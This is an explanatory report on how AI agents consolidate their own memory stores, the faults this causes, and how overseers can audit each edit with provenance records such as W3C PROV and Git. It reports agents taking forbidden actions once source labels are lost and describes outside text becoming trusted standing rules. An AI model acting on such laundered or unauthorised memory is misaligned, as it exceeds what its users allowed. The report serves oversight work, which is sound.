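# Provenance tracking for self-edited agent memory: how overseers can audit what an AI agent added, merged or deleted

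## How agents rewrite their own memory and what an overseer has to ask

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so many agents save notes. These notes make up the agent's memory store, which in its simplest form is a folder of text files. Each note is a memory entry, such as a fact about a user or a lesson from a failed attempt.

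A language model can also hold information in its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, such as the current conversation and the results of its tool calls, and it is gone when the session ends. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a 6 November article on the company's Claude models, covers what a model learns from experience and carries across sessions. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a long Chinese account of the article, this excludes changes to the weights and learning within a single conversation. It also excludes compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier turns of a long conversation so that it can continue in a fresh window.

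An overseer is a person or team responsible for checking an agent and able to correct, restrict or stop it. A memory store is much easier for an overseer to inspect than weights because it is ordinary text that anyone with access can read. But the text keeps changing, and much of the rewriting happens while nobody is using the agent.

### Why agents consolidate

An agent writes most of its notes during a task, before it can know which will matter. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for its memory-rewriting feature, describes these writes as "local and incremental". Over many sessions, the memory store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and entries that are no longer true.

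The November article describes an extreme case from the video game Pokémon Red. Anthropic gave its models a folder for notes and looked at the contents after about 10,000 steps. The older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had made 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge (badges mark progress in the game). Its notes went out of date as the game moved on, and it spent more and more of its effort searching them. At one point it began a fourth "main" memory folder, then spent the next 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without moving in the game. The newer Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one overview file, and four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) gives the sizes of the two stores as about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. The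 larger store was clearly cluttered, but the models differ in much besides their note-taking, so the difference in badges is only weak evidence about the effect of memory.

Stale entries can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent that only appended to its memory scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31.

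The usual remedy is consolidation, in which a language model rewrites the store by adding, merging, changing or deleting entries. Researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley proposed the more general idea of "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses the idle time between interactions to reorganise the information it has. Anthropic calls its own version dreaming, by analogy with how the sleeping brain replays recent experience and stores some of it in long-term memory.

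One execution of the process, called a consolidation run, goes roughly as follows. The model receives the existing store and a batch of transcripts, which are raw records of the messages, tool calls and results from past sessions. In Anthropic's system, according to A2X's recap of a company workshop, a coordinating agent starts one sub-agent for each session, and each sub-agent checks facts and adds dates and identifiers. The model then groups entries on the same subject, including those that repeat or contradict one another. It writes one entry to replace several near-copies, updates old values that have lapsed, and adds entries for patterns that show up only across sessions. It leaves whatever it judges redundant or outdated out of the finished store. When the agent next starts work, it reads the new text as its memory.

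### What dreaming is for

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists five jobs for dreaming: correcting errors in notes, building linked pages that work like a wiki, moving the most valuable notes to where every new session will load them, organising memory around a particular goal, and filling gaps that earlier sessions left.

Error correction matters most to an overseer, and the article's example of it comes from the same game. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A one-way drop near the entrance sends the player back along the earlier route. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a building on the west side of the mountain, as its landmark, but wrote down that it was on the east side. When Claude left the building, it therefore assumed it had already crossed the mountain and added a note that Mt. Moon was done. A few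 steps later it fell down the drop. The navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude blamed the fall on having walked too far west and kept the false note.

Anthropic then ran a dream over the folder that contained the error. Claude compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back to Mt. Moon, crossed it and reached the next town, Cerulean City. According to 机器之心, in the run that kept the false note, Claude fell back to the earlier route three times, retreated to a town before the mountain and never reached Cerulean City.

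This is one case, published by the company that sells the feature. It suits the method unusually well because the transcripts of a game record where everything is. A note about a customer's preferences has no comparable record to check it against. Still, the mechanism is sound, because an agent that rereads its own notes without the transcripts has no way to catch the error.

Dreaming also helped with large bodies of documents. Over 128 sessions, Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought. On 25 test questions, Claude met 13% of the grading criteria using only the wiki as it stood after two sessions, and 48% using only the finished wiki. It met 53% with search alone and 61% with both search and the finished wiki.

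In another trial, on a simulated company acquisition, several agents at first wrote into one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's work. The legal brief that Claude produced from the resulting wiki covered only 41 of 57 graded facts. Coverage rose after Claude revised the instructions, largely to reduce merging, so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word.

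### Four operations, and why merging is the hardest to audit

Every change an agent makes in a consolidation run is one of four operations. It can add an entry that had no predecessor in the store, update an entry by replacing its text with newer text, delete an entry, or merge several entries by writing one in their place.

An overseer can check an addition against the transcripts. For an update, the overseer can compare the old text with the new if the system keeps versions, which are copies of an entry saved after each change. The overseer can see a deletion if the system leaves a tombstone, a record that replaces the entry and shows that it was removed.

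Merges are harder to audit. Suppose a coding assistant has three notes from three sessions: Dana wants tabs in the Go service; Dana asked for spaces in the Python scripts; Dana complained about spaces in a Go file. In one run, the assistant merges them into "Dana prefers tabs". The new note is plausible, and two of the three old notes support it, but it omits the exception for Python, the dates and the fact that the notes disagreed. Comparing the store before and after the run doesn't help much, because the comparison lists three deletions and one addition with nothing to connect them. The overseer has to guess that the new note came from the old ones, and in a run that changed hundreds of entries the guess will often be wrong.

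The sources may also disappear. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls provenance "the first casualty of consolidation", because summarising turns many sourced episodes into one unsourced summary. The survey calls the result corroboration laundering, meaning that a reader of the summary can no longer see how many independent observations supported it or how good they were. How much is permanently lost depends on the product. Anthropic's dreams leave the input store untouched and write a separate one. According to Arize, a vendor of monitoring software for AI systems, OpenAI rewrites memory in place, so each pass starts from the output of the last.

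### What "unsupervised" means

Consolidation is unsupervised when the agent starts using edits to its memory without a person approving each one first. Developers choose whether to allow this. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced dreaming in May, describes two options, letting the process update memory automatically or having people review the changes before they take effect. But dreaming is meant to spare people from maintaining the memory store by hand, and a team that reads every edit loses much of that benefit.

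The model that writes the memory also judges it, and a review button does not fix that. In Anthropic's system, the developer picks one model to run the whole pipeline, so the same model checks facts and rewrites entries. If it tends to make a certain mistake when writing, it may well miss that mistake when checking. The May announcement also introduced a separate grader for the work that agents hand in, which runs in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning cannot sway the grade. The announcement describes no such grader for memory edits.

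### The overseer's five questions

Somebody outside the process therefore has to be able to check it. The Mt. Moon note shows what that involves.

1. What changed? The overseer needs the old text and the new text of each entry, and needs to know which old entries a new one replaced. Here a landmark moved from the east side of a mountain to the west.

2. What did the change rest on? Claude corrected the note by reading transcripts. An overseer would want to know which transcripts, and which passages in them.

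3. Do those sources support the new text? A source can feed into an entry without justifying it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, keep the two relations apart for this reason, and treat text that derives from a source which does not support it as a distinct kind of error. In a memory store the result is an unsupported memory: an entry that says something the history available at the time of writing does not establish. The original note about the Pokémon Center was one.

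4. Can the overseer trust the record? Answers to the first three questions are worth little if the agent, or an intruder, could have edited the evidence. A tamper-evident record is one in which later alteration can be detected, even if nothing prevents it. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the 71 works they reviewed.

5. What did the change go on to influence? The false location gave rise to a second false note, that Mt. Moon was done, and to three falls down the same drop. Someone who corrected the location alone would still have the second note to find. Ding and colleagues see this as a general weakness, in that a corrected fact can sit in a store beside stale entries that the old version produced. Position matters as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file into every session, so an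 error near the top of that file reaches all of them.

Only the third question requires judgement about meaning. An overseer can largely answer the other four from good records, but can't answer any of them without records.

### Provenance, lineage and the audit trail

Most software already keeps an activity log, which lists events in chronological order. For example, a log might show that a process wrote to the file preferences.md at 02:14 and deleted another file at 02:15. An overseer can use the log to find out whether and when a run took place. But the log doesn't show how the two events are related, so the overseer can't tell whether the process merged the deleted file's contents into preferences.md or discarded them.

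Provenance is the record of what an entry was made from, by which process, when and on whose behalf. Lineage is the part of provenance that records which sources and earlier entries an entry was derived from. A lineage graph shows each source and entry as a point, with an arrow from each one to any entry derived from it. The entry about Dana's tabs would have three arrows leading in, and the overseer could follow each of them back to a session. An audit trail is the stored history of changes and their provenance, in a form an overseer can inspect later.

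Commercial products offer some provenance tracking. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows developers which agent and session a memory came from, and lets them restore an earlier version. This is nearly full provenance for a note that an agent wrote while working. But the session that wrote a consolidated entry is the consolidation run, and the overseer wants to know which earlier sessions that run drew on.

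Ding and colleagues give a formal account of what a complete entry would carry. They write it as a record of eight fields,

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

where v is the content. The field a holds the authority that allows the entry to affect what the agent does, c the scope in which the agent may use it, and m the rules for revising it. The provenance chain p lists the sources and transformations that produced the entry, and r links it to the decisions it influenced. The last two are k, the kind of entry (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment), and τ, a timestamp. An overseer needs p to find out what a change rested on and r to find out what it led to. Most memory systems, the survey finds, represent only v explicitly.

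Research has focused more on retrieving and writing memories than on auditing them or undoing changes. Of the 435 works in the survey, which is meant as a map of the field and not a full census, 269 deal with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them. Auditing comes up in 88, and 27 offer some form of rollback, which returns an entry or a whole store to an earlier version.

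## What goes wrong in consolidation

Consolidation can damage a memory store even when every source transcript is sound. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed this by giving language models good experience to learn from and then reading the notes they wrote.

Much of the work uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then write a program that applies it to new grids. The researchers generated their own puzzles, called ARC-AGI Stream, in six families. A puzzle's family determines which shapes the rule acts on, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and a separate setting determines what happens to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. Because the researchers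 knew each puzzle's family and right answer, they could tell when a memory entry was wrong, and often how it had gone wrong.

### Seven faults

Repeated rewriting removes detail. In one test, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory of a single puzzle 50 times. The puzzle's rule was to recolour the largest object. After the first rewrite, the entry still included "max size" as an example of what to compute. After the fiftieth, the reference to size was gone, and the instruction was to find the maximum of a "derived per-object numeric attribute". The entry was still true, but too vague to help a solver much.

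Consolidation can also remove the conditions under which a rule applies. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by typing commands, a desk lamp matters only when the task is to examine something under light, as in 8 of the 48 test tasks. After 200 rounds of rewriting by the small model GPT-5-nano, 21 of the 38 entries in one store included an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on cases that only looked similar and on tasks the agent could already do. Narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons reduced the harm and kept the benefit, so the rules themselves had been sound. *NavHarness* (2026), a study of agents that find their way around houses, describes a related error in which consolidation turns "I did not need to" into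 "do not".

Wrong grouping happens when the model draws one lesson from episodes that have little in common. GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles from the six families, updating its memory after each puzzle, and ended with a single entry about shapes inside a frame. A new puzzle then required only erasing every object of one colour. The model got all ten test grids right without memory but none with it, because the memory led it to treat the coloured object as a frame and return an empty grid. In a more extreme case, GPT-5-nano merged 50 ALFWorld entries into one in a single step, cutting the store from 48,506 characters to 1,960. Three agents that used the store then completed between 6 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks.

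Narrow experience leads to overfitting, where a rule fits the few cases it came from and little else. When the researchers fed a model puzzles from one family over and over, its memory kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A coding assistant would make the same mistake if it saw three test failures that all happened to occur on Fridays and recorded that the tests fail on Fridays.

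Some entries describe relations that the model invented. In one run, the researchers included GPT-5.4's failed attempts in the material, hoping the model would use them to remove bad entries. Instead, it found patterns in the failed code and wrote a rule about "glyph-like" objects whose strokes shift sideways. No puzzle contained such objects, yet two of the five entries left at the end were versions of this rule. The researchers traced the rule to a recurring line of failed code that erased the leftmost cell of a row.

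Consolidation can also lose track of who said something. A note may read "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user said so or someone else did in a message. The claim may well be true, but only the user's own statement would justify changing the address on their account.

A lost source label is most dangerous when the text came from outside, such as from a web page or a tool's output. An agent that summarises a procedure from a document may store it as a standing rule that the user never approved. Later the agent finds the rule among its own notes, in its own words, with nothing to show that it came from an outside source. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* gives the example of a note to always use the production database, which is only text until an agent acts on it.

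*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for both of these source faults with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that could not authorise its use. The researchers tried seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave at least one claim more authority than its source allowed, and in the other it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 17.8% of these claims with too much authority, stored 8.2% with the source's limits intact and left out the rest. About two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored therefore had too much authority.

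The missing labels affected what agents did next. When the source was removed from their notes, agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of trials. They took the same action in 49.4% of trials where the user had authorised it, so they barely distinguished the two cases. Adding a separate label that recorded each claim's authority cut the rate of forbidden actions to 5.8%.

### GPT-5.4 on puzzles it had already solved

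Zhang and colleagues measured the harm from faulty memory most directly with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They showed the model these puzzles with correct solutions and had it write down what it learned. In the streamed version, it updated its memory after every puzzle and went through the set ten times. In the batched version, it consolidated the whole set in one update. The model then tried the puzzles again with its notes in the prompt.

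The model solved 10 of the 19 puzzles (52.6%) with the streamed memory and at least 18 with the batched memory. The paper's body gives GPT-5.4's accuracy as about 54%, which means it failed on about 46% of the puzzles. The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Streamed memory averaged 55.8% and batched memory 70.0%, so the gap persisted. But the batched score was well below its earlier level, which suggests that the starting score of 100% was partly luck. The researchers had picked these 19 puzzles because the model solved them all, and a model that solves some puzzles by chance will miss some of them next time, with or without memory.

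A larger set gives a fairer estimate. It contains the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

| Condition | Mean accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The loss of 20 points is large, though less than half of what the original result suggests. The right-hand column matters more to an overseer. After one pass the average had dropped by only 3.4 points, yet the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. To keep the average that high, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory had made the model more reliable on the puzzles the memory suited, but unable to solve the rest. An overseer who tracked only the average score would have seen little sign of this problem.

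### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 solved puzzles, made it update its memory after each, and limited the changes it could make to existing entries. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory at all | 38.6% |
| Rewrite entries in place | 43.2% |
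| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

Deletion was fairly harmless. The model did better when it could remove whole entries than when it could only add them, and far better than when it could rewrite them. Hiding the old entries from the model also helped, presumably because it could no longer build on its earlier mistakes. But a model that can't see its store can't avoid adding duplicates. In a version with eight puzzles per update, the hidden store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually outgrew the model's context window.

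The paper attributes the last gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost the first time the model summarises a puzzle. Another possible explanation is that code was more useful to the model than prose. The 76.6% comes from solutions kept as program code, while solutions kept as ordinary prose scored 70.4%, practically the same as the best consolidated store. Small differences elsewhere in the table also deserve caution. The score for in-place rewriting varied by about 7 points from run to run, so its gap to the 50.0% below it could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap to 64.0%.

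Less frequent updates also helped. With 32 puzzles per update, even a model that could rewrite entries reached 59.0%. Prompt length alone was not the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy with one damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the best instructions had the model treat its memory as only a tentative hint.

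### Agents that manage their own memory

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided when the model had to update its memory. Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control of their memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. Each model could inspect, revise and delete its notes over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step of peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
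| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 finished at 48%, ten points below its peak but eight points above its no-memory score. The paper's caption to these results is therefore wrong that every model ended at or below its no-memory score.

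The test had only 50 puzzles, so each is worth two percentage points. Each model's peak is also the best of several noisy scores, so some drop from it would be likely even if the memory had stayed equally good. Comparing the final scores with the scores without memory avoids that problem. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer puzzles than they had without memory, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more. Two of the models lost 22 points from their peaks, which is decent evidence that the benefit of memory fades. There is only weak evidence that capable models end up doing worse with memory than without it.

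### How far the result carries

In puzzles with one exact rule, a slightly wrong note gives a completely wrong answer. But Zhang and colleagues saw similar declines elsewhere. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one memory method scored 0.64 after 8 examples and 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory. They also tested seven published memory systems, and each fell from its peak in at least one setting. The size of the falls varied with the model. On WebShop, they ranged from 6.4 to 21.1 points with GPT-5.4-mini and from 0 to 7.6 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

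The closest thing to an independent replication came in October, when *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored raw records of past tasks with agents that stored lessons drawn from them. The comparison covered three open-weight models on three benchmarks. Lessons did worse than raw records in seven of the nine settings, with an average success rate of 49.0% against 53.5%, but in all nine the agents with stored lessons beat a basic agent with no memory. For ordinary agent tasks, consolidated notes probably tend to be better than no memory and worse than the records they came from.

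Other late-2026 results are more favourable to consolidation. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Hippocam that repeatedly summarises its history but keeps the originals, which it can reopen. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Hippocam scored 78.7%, while a version that cut off old history instead of summarising it scored 65.7%. On a test with facts that changed over time, blocking access to the originals lowered accuracy from 41% to 27%.

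*LiveMACE* (2026), which tested agents in changing markets, found the opposite of the decline seen on the puzzles. For the DeepSeek and Grok models, the advantage of having memory grew late in the run, and for Gemini it went from negative to positive. In one pair of runs from *NavHarness*, an agent with consolidated notes reached a boiler in 94 steps by a route it remembered, while an agent without them took 317.

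Even in the favourable studies, memory could hurt performance when the tasks changed. Zeng and colleagues moved agents from household chores to science experiments. Agents using the memory system Mem0 made 50.7% progress on the new tasks when they started with an empty memory, but 22.6% when they kept their old one. Four of the seven systems did worse with their old memory, although Hippocam and one other did much better.

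These findings are compatible, since the worst losses came from frequent rewriting that discarded the earlier text, while Hippocam preserved its originals and did well. Anthropic's dreams also keep the original store, which may be part of why the company reports gains. Raw records can't replace consolidation, because they grow without limit. But an overseer has good reason to be most suspicious of small, frequent updates that overwrite what they summarise.

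Keeping the original memories doesn't guarantee that an agent's memory is reliable, because the originals can be flawed. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), biased experiences passed on their bias even when consolidation was perfect, and the effect appeared once 20% of the memories were biased. A consolidated note that inherited its bias this way would agree with its sources, so an overseer who compared them would not detect the bias.

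Errors may also survive deletion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe a loop in which a faulty rule affects what the agent does, the transcript records those actions, and a later update derives the same rule again from the transcript. Their evidence is an association between older and newer entries, which is consistent with such a loop but doesn't prove it. To check for one, an overseer would need to know which entries the agent had read before each session.

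### Which record reveals which fault

ARC-AGI Stream also shows how an audit can catch a fault. Whenever GPT-5.4 rewrote its memory, it had to list the old entries and puzzles behind each new or merged entry. Zhang and colleagues used these lists to trace one entry back through its earlier versions. The first version covered puzzles with a frame and noted that the shapes inside sometimes need mirroring. A later version dropped the mirroring and added a step for recolouring. The last dropped the recolouring and added a step for moving the shapes. Each version reads well by itself, and only comparing them shows that the model kept dropping one case as it added another.

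Links to sources can also help the agent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of them to a memory entry the agent had followed, including 70 cases where the entry was wrong and 41 where it was valid but didn't apply. The researchers then linked each lesson to a record of the task it came from and let the agent consult that record. Failures from wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. The agent's failure rate on all tasks it could normally solve without memory fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. When rerun with no memory, the agent failed 9.7% of these tasks, so chance alone accounts for many such failures.

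The table below matches each fault to the record an overseer would need.

| Fault | Record that would reveal it | What the overseer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | Every earlier version of the entry | A name, number or exception that disappears between versions |
| Lost conditions of use | Earlier versions, and the transcripts behind the rule | A rule stated for all tasks that comes from one kind of task |
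| Wrongly grouped episodes | Links from a merged entry to everything that went into it | Sources that deal with different problems |
| Rules overfitted to few cases | A list of the separate sessions behind the entry | A general rule that rests on two or three near-identical sessions |
| Invented relations | The exact transcript passages behind each claim, and whether the task succeeded | A claim with no passage behind it, or only a failed attempt |
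| Lost source labels | A field for who made the claim, kept through every merge | A "user fact" that first appears in someone else's message |
| Outside text turned into a trusted note | The full chain back to the original text, and any approval by the user | A standing rule that starts in a web page or tool result, with no approval |

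## Recording each addition, merge and deletion

An overseer can't reconstruct most of these records from a finished memory store, so the system has to write them during the run, in a form that someone else can read months later.

PROV, a general model of provenance, is a suitable form for these records and predates today's agents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its terms, which apply equally to files, cars and paintings.

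### The W3C provenance model

PROV describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a document or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This term is broader than "AI agent" and covers people, organisations and running software.

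Named relations connect them. The names are in the past tense because they record what happened, as opposed to what may happen.

| Relation | What it records |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from an earlier one, which someone transformed, updated or built on |
| wasInvalidatedBy | An activity ended an entity |
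| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had responsibility for an activity, and may have followed a plan |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, which keeps some of the responsibility |

Diagrams from the W3C working group show each entity's generation and invalidation, each with a time and an activity. A memory entry also has a beginning and an end, and an overseer wants to know what caused each.

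Because an entity has fixed aspects, one object can correspond to several entities. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can be two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. In a memory store, each version of an entry is its own entity, and an edit produces a new entity derived from the old one.

PROV also separates use from derivation. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a consolidation run may read hundreds of entries and transcripts to write a note that depends on three of them. If the software records only what the run read, every new note will seem to derive from all of it.

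PROV doesn't specify how to establish that one entity derives from another. In consolidation, the easiest method is to have the model list its own sources, as GPT-5.4 had to in the puzzle experiments, but the model may list them wrongly. Other methods estimate from outside which sources influenced an entry. Wang and colleagues treat how a system obtained a link as a separate attribute. This is sensible because an overseer should trust a link that the software logged more than one that the model reported.

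### One merge, written out

Suppose an agent that helps a team release software has two notes about who approves deploying new versions to production, the live system that customers use. Note m1 reads "Dana approves production deploys", and m2 reads "Lee approves while Dana is on leave until 14 June". Early on 2 June, a consolidation run merges them into m3, "Lee approves deploys". The run also reads m4, a note about Fridays, but doesn't change it.

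A simplified PROV record of the run looks like this:

```
entity(m1, "Dana approves production deploys")
entity(m2, "Lee approves while Dana is on leave until 14 June")
entity(m3, "Lee approves deploys")
entity(m4, "No deploys after noon on Fridays")
entity(instructions-v4)
activity(run-7, 2 June 02:10, 2 June 02:16)
agent(memory-model)
agent(platform-team)

used(run-7, m1)
used(run-7, m2)
used(run-7, m4)
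wasGeneratedBy(m3, run-7, 2 June 02:14)
wasDerivedFrom(m3, m1)
wasDerivedFrom(m3, m2)
wasInvalidatedBy(m1, run-7, 2 June 02:14)
wasInvalidatedBy(m2, run-7, 2 June 02:14)

wasAssociatedWith(run-7, memory-model, instructions-v4)
actedOnBehalfOf(memory-model, platform-team)
```

An auditor can see that m3 replaced m1 and m2 at 02:14 and that m4 contributed nothing to m3. The model was following version 4 of its instructions, and the platform team is responsible for the result. Because the record includes the old text, the auditor can also see that the merge dropped the word "production", the end date and the reason for Lee's role. Without "production", m3 now covers test systems as well.

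None of this does any harm until 15 June, when Dana is back and the agent still sends every request to Lee. Anyone who checks the store that day will find one short, plausible sentence, and only the record shows that it used to have an end date.

The other operations leave different patterns, so software can sort the changes in a run by type before anyone reads the text. An addition generates an entity derived from a transcript and invalidates nothing. An update invalidates one version of an entity and generates another derived from it. A deletion invalidates an entity without producing a new entry derived from it, and the saved record of that invalidation serves as the tombstone.

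The record above stops at m1 and m2, so the auditor would need further links from those notes to their transcripts to find out whether Dana ever had this authority. Even a correct link can lead to an outdated source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines a case in which a memory came from a source record dated day 31, a newer record replaced that source on day 68, and an agent had to make a decision on day 79. The link from the memory to its source was correct throughout, but nothing in the memory's text indicated that the source had been corrected. A system therefore has to record when a source stops being valid, as well as when an entry does.

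### The planned steps and the steps that ran

Provenance tracking has a long history in workflow systems, which run chains of data-processing steps, often for scientists. Researchers distinguish prospective provenance, which describes the planned steps, from retrospective provenance, which describes what ran, with the actual inputs, outputs and times.

PROV's relations all describe what has already happened, but they can refer to a plan, such as instructions-v4 in the example. Plans change, so Moreau and Missier make the plan an entity with its own provenance. They also point out that recording the plan lets someone check whether the execution followed it.

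An overseer needs both kinds to explain m3. If the instructions required the model to preserve every date, the model failed to follow them, and the team might add a check or try another model. If the instructions asked for the shortest possible entries, the model followed them and will probably cut dates from other entries too. Without the saved instructions, the overseer can't tell which case applies.

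In a conventional workflow, the same script and data usually give the same result, so the plan determines most of what happens. Instructions for consolidating memory don't specify which entries the model will merge or how it will word the result. The retrospective record therefore has to include the input and output of each model call.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025), by Souza and colleagues, extends W3C PROV to cover such calls. Their open-source system records an agent's prompts, responses and decisions in near real time, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It links these records to the rest of the workflow and to later outcomes, so an investigator can trace an error that passes from one agent's output into another's input. The team tested it on workflows that spanned local devices, cloud services and supercomputers.

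For run-7, this would add the model call that wrote m3 as a step between the old notes and the new one. The auditor could open the prompt and check whether it contained all of m2. If an earlier sub-agent had already shortened m2 to "Lee approves", the error would have come from that step rather than the merge.

### Four ways to store the history

PROV provides a vocabulary but doesn't specify how to store the records. The main options are snapshots, event logs, version control and graphs of immutable revisions.

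A **snapshot** is a full copy of the store, and a **diff** lists the differences between two snapshots. A developer can add snapshots without changing the agent's code, and the diff will include changes that the software failed to log. Anthropic's dreams produce a pair of snapshots automatically because they write to a separate output store. Storage space is rarely a problem. A year of nightly copies of a store the size of Claude Fable 5's Pokémon notes would take up about 16 megabytes. But a diff doesn't connect deleted notes to the note that replaced them, and it misses intermediate changes made between the two snapshots. Snapshots suit small stores with infrequent runs, and they are a good check on any other method.

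An event log is a list of operations that the system only adds to. Replaying a complete log up to a given moment rebuilds the store as it stood then. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a log alongside a version history for each entry. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and has no official standing. In this design, the log also records events that leave entries unchanged, such as a refused request for access. The store rejects any update based on an outdated version, which would have stopped the agents in Anthropic's simulated acquisition from silently overwriting each other's contract terms.

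Logs suit busy stores with many writers. But they do not record changes that bypass the logging code, so the replayed log is worth comparing with an occasional snapshot.

**Version control with Git.** Programmers use Git to track changes to code. Each saved change, called a commit, records the state of a set of files with an author, a time and a message. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) used Git to store an agent's reasoning and lessons, and compared it with three other kinds of store. They measured the overhead with 40 lessons.

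| Store | Time per write | Time per read | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text file | 0.51 ms | under 0.01 ms | 69 KB |
| Graph held in memory | 0.14 ms | 0.35 ms | 184 KB |
| Git | 15.4 ms | 48.0 ms | 191 KB |
| Vector database, which searches by meaning | 30.4 ms | 20.3 ms | 656 KB |

Writing to Git took about 30 times as long as writing to a text file and used nearly three times the space. Neither difference matters much here. Committing 1,000 changes during a run would take about 15 seconds, and a single model call can take seconds.

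The choice of store had no reliable effect on accuracy. In an early test with 40 questions, an agent with Git memory scored 15 points higher than one with no memory, but with 98 questions the gap was one point. Shekar and colleagues therefore recommend Git for its audit features, not for better answers. For example, an auditor can search for every commit that added or removed a given phrase. A search for "14 June" would lead to run-7.

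A plain log with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) for each entry would provide much of this, as Shekar and colleagues acknowledge. Git's main advantage is that it can combine two agents' histories and flag conflicts. They tested this by planting five contradictions in memories from two processes. Git flagged all five when each topic had its own file, while joining the memories without Git kept all five without warning. Detection depended on this layout. When each lesson's file name came from a hash of its content, contradictory lessons were stored in separate files and Git flagged no conflict. Git would therefore flag the notes about Dana and Lee only if both were kept in the same file, such as deploy-approver.md. The test used placeholder lessons, so it showed that the mechanism works but not how often it would help.

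In Git, "merge" means combining two versions of a whole store, not consolidating entries within one. If run-7 deletes the files for m1 and m2 and creates one for m3, Git records three file changes in one commit, but not that m3 came from m1 and m2. Making a separate commit for each merge and listing the source entries in its message records that link. A single commit for the whole run would have the same problem as diffs. With that precaution, Git suits memory already stored as text files, especially where the overseers are engineers.

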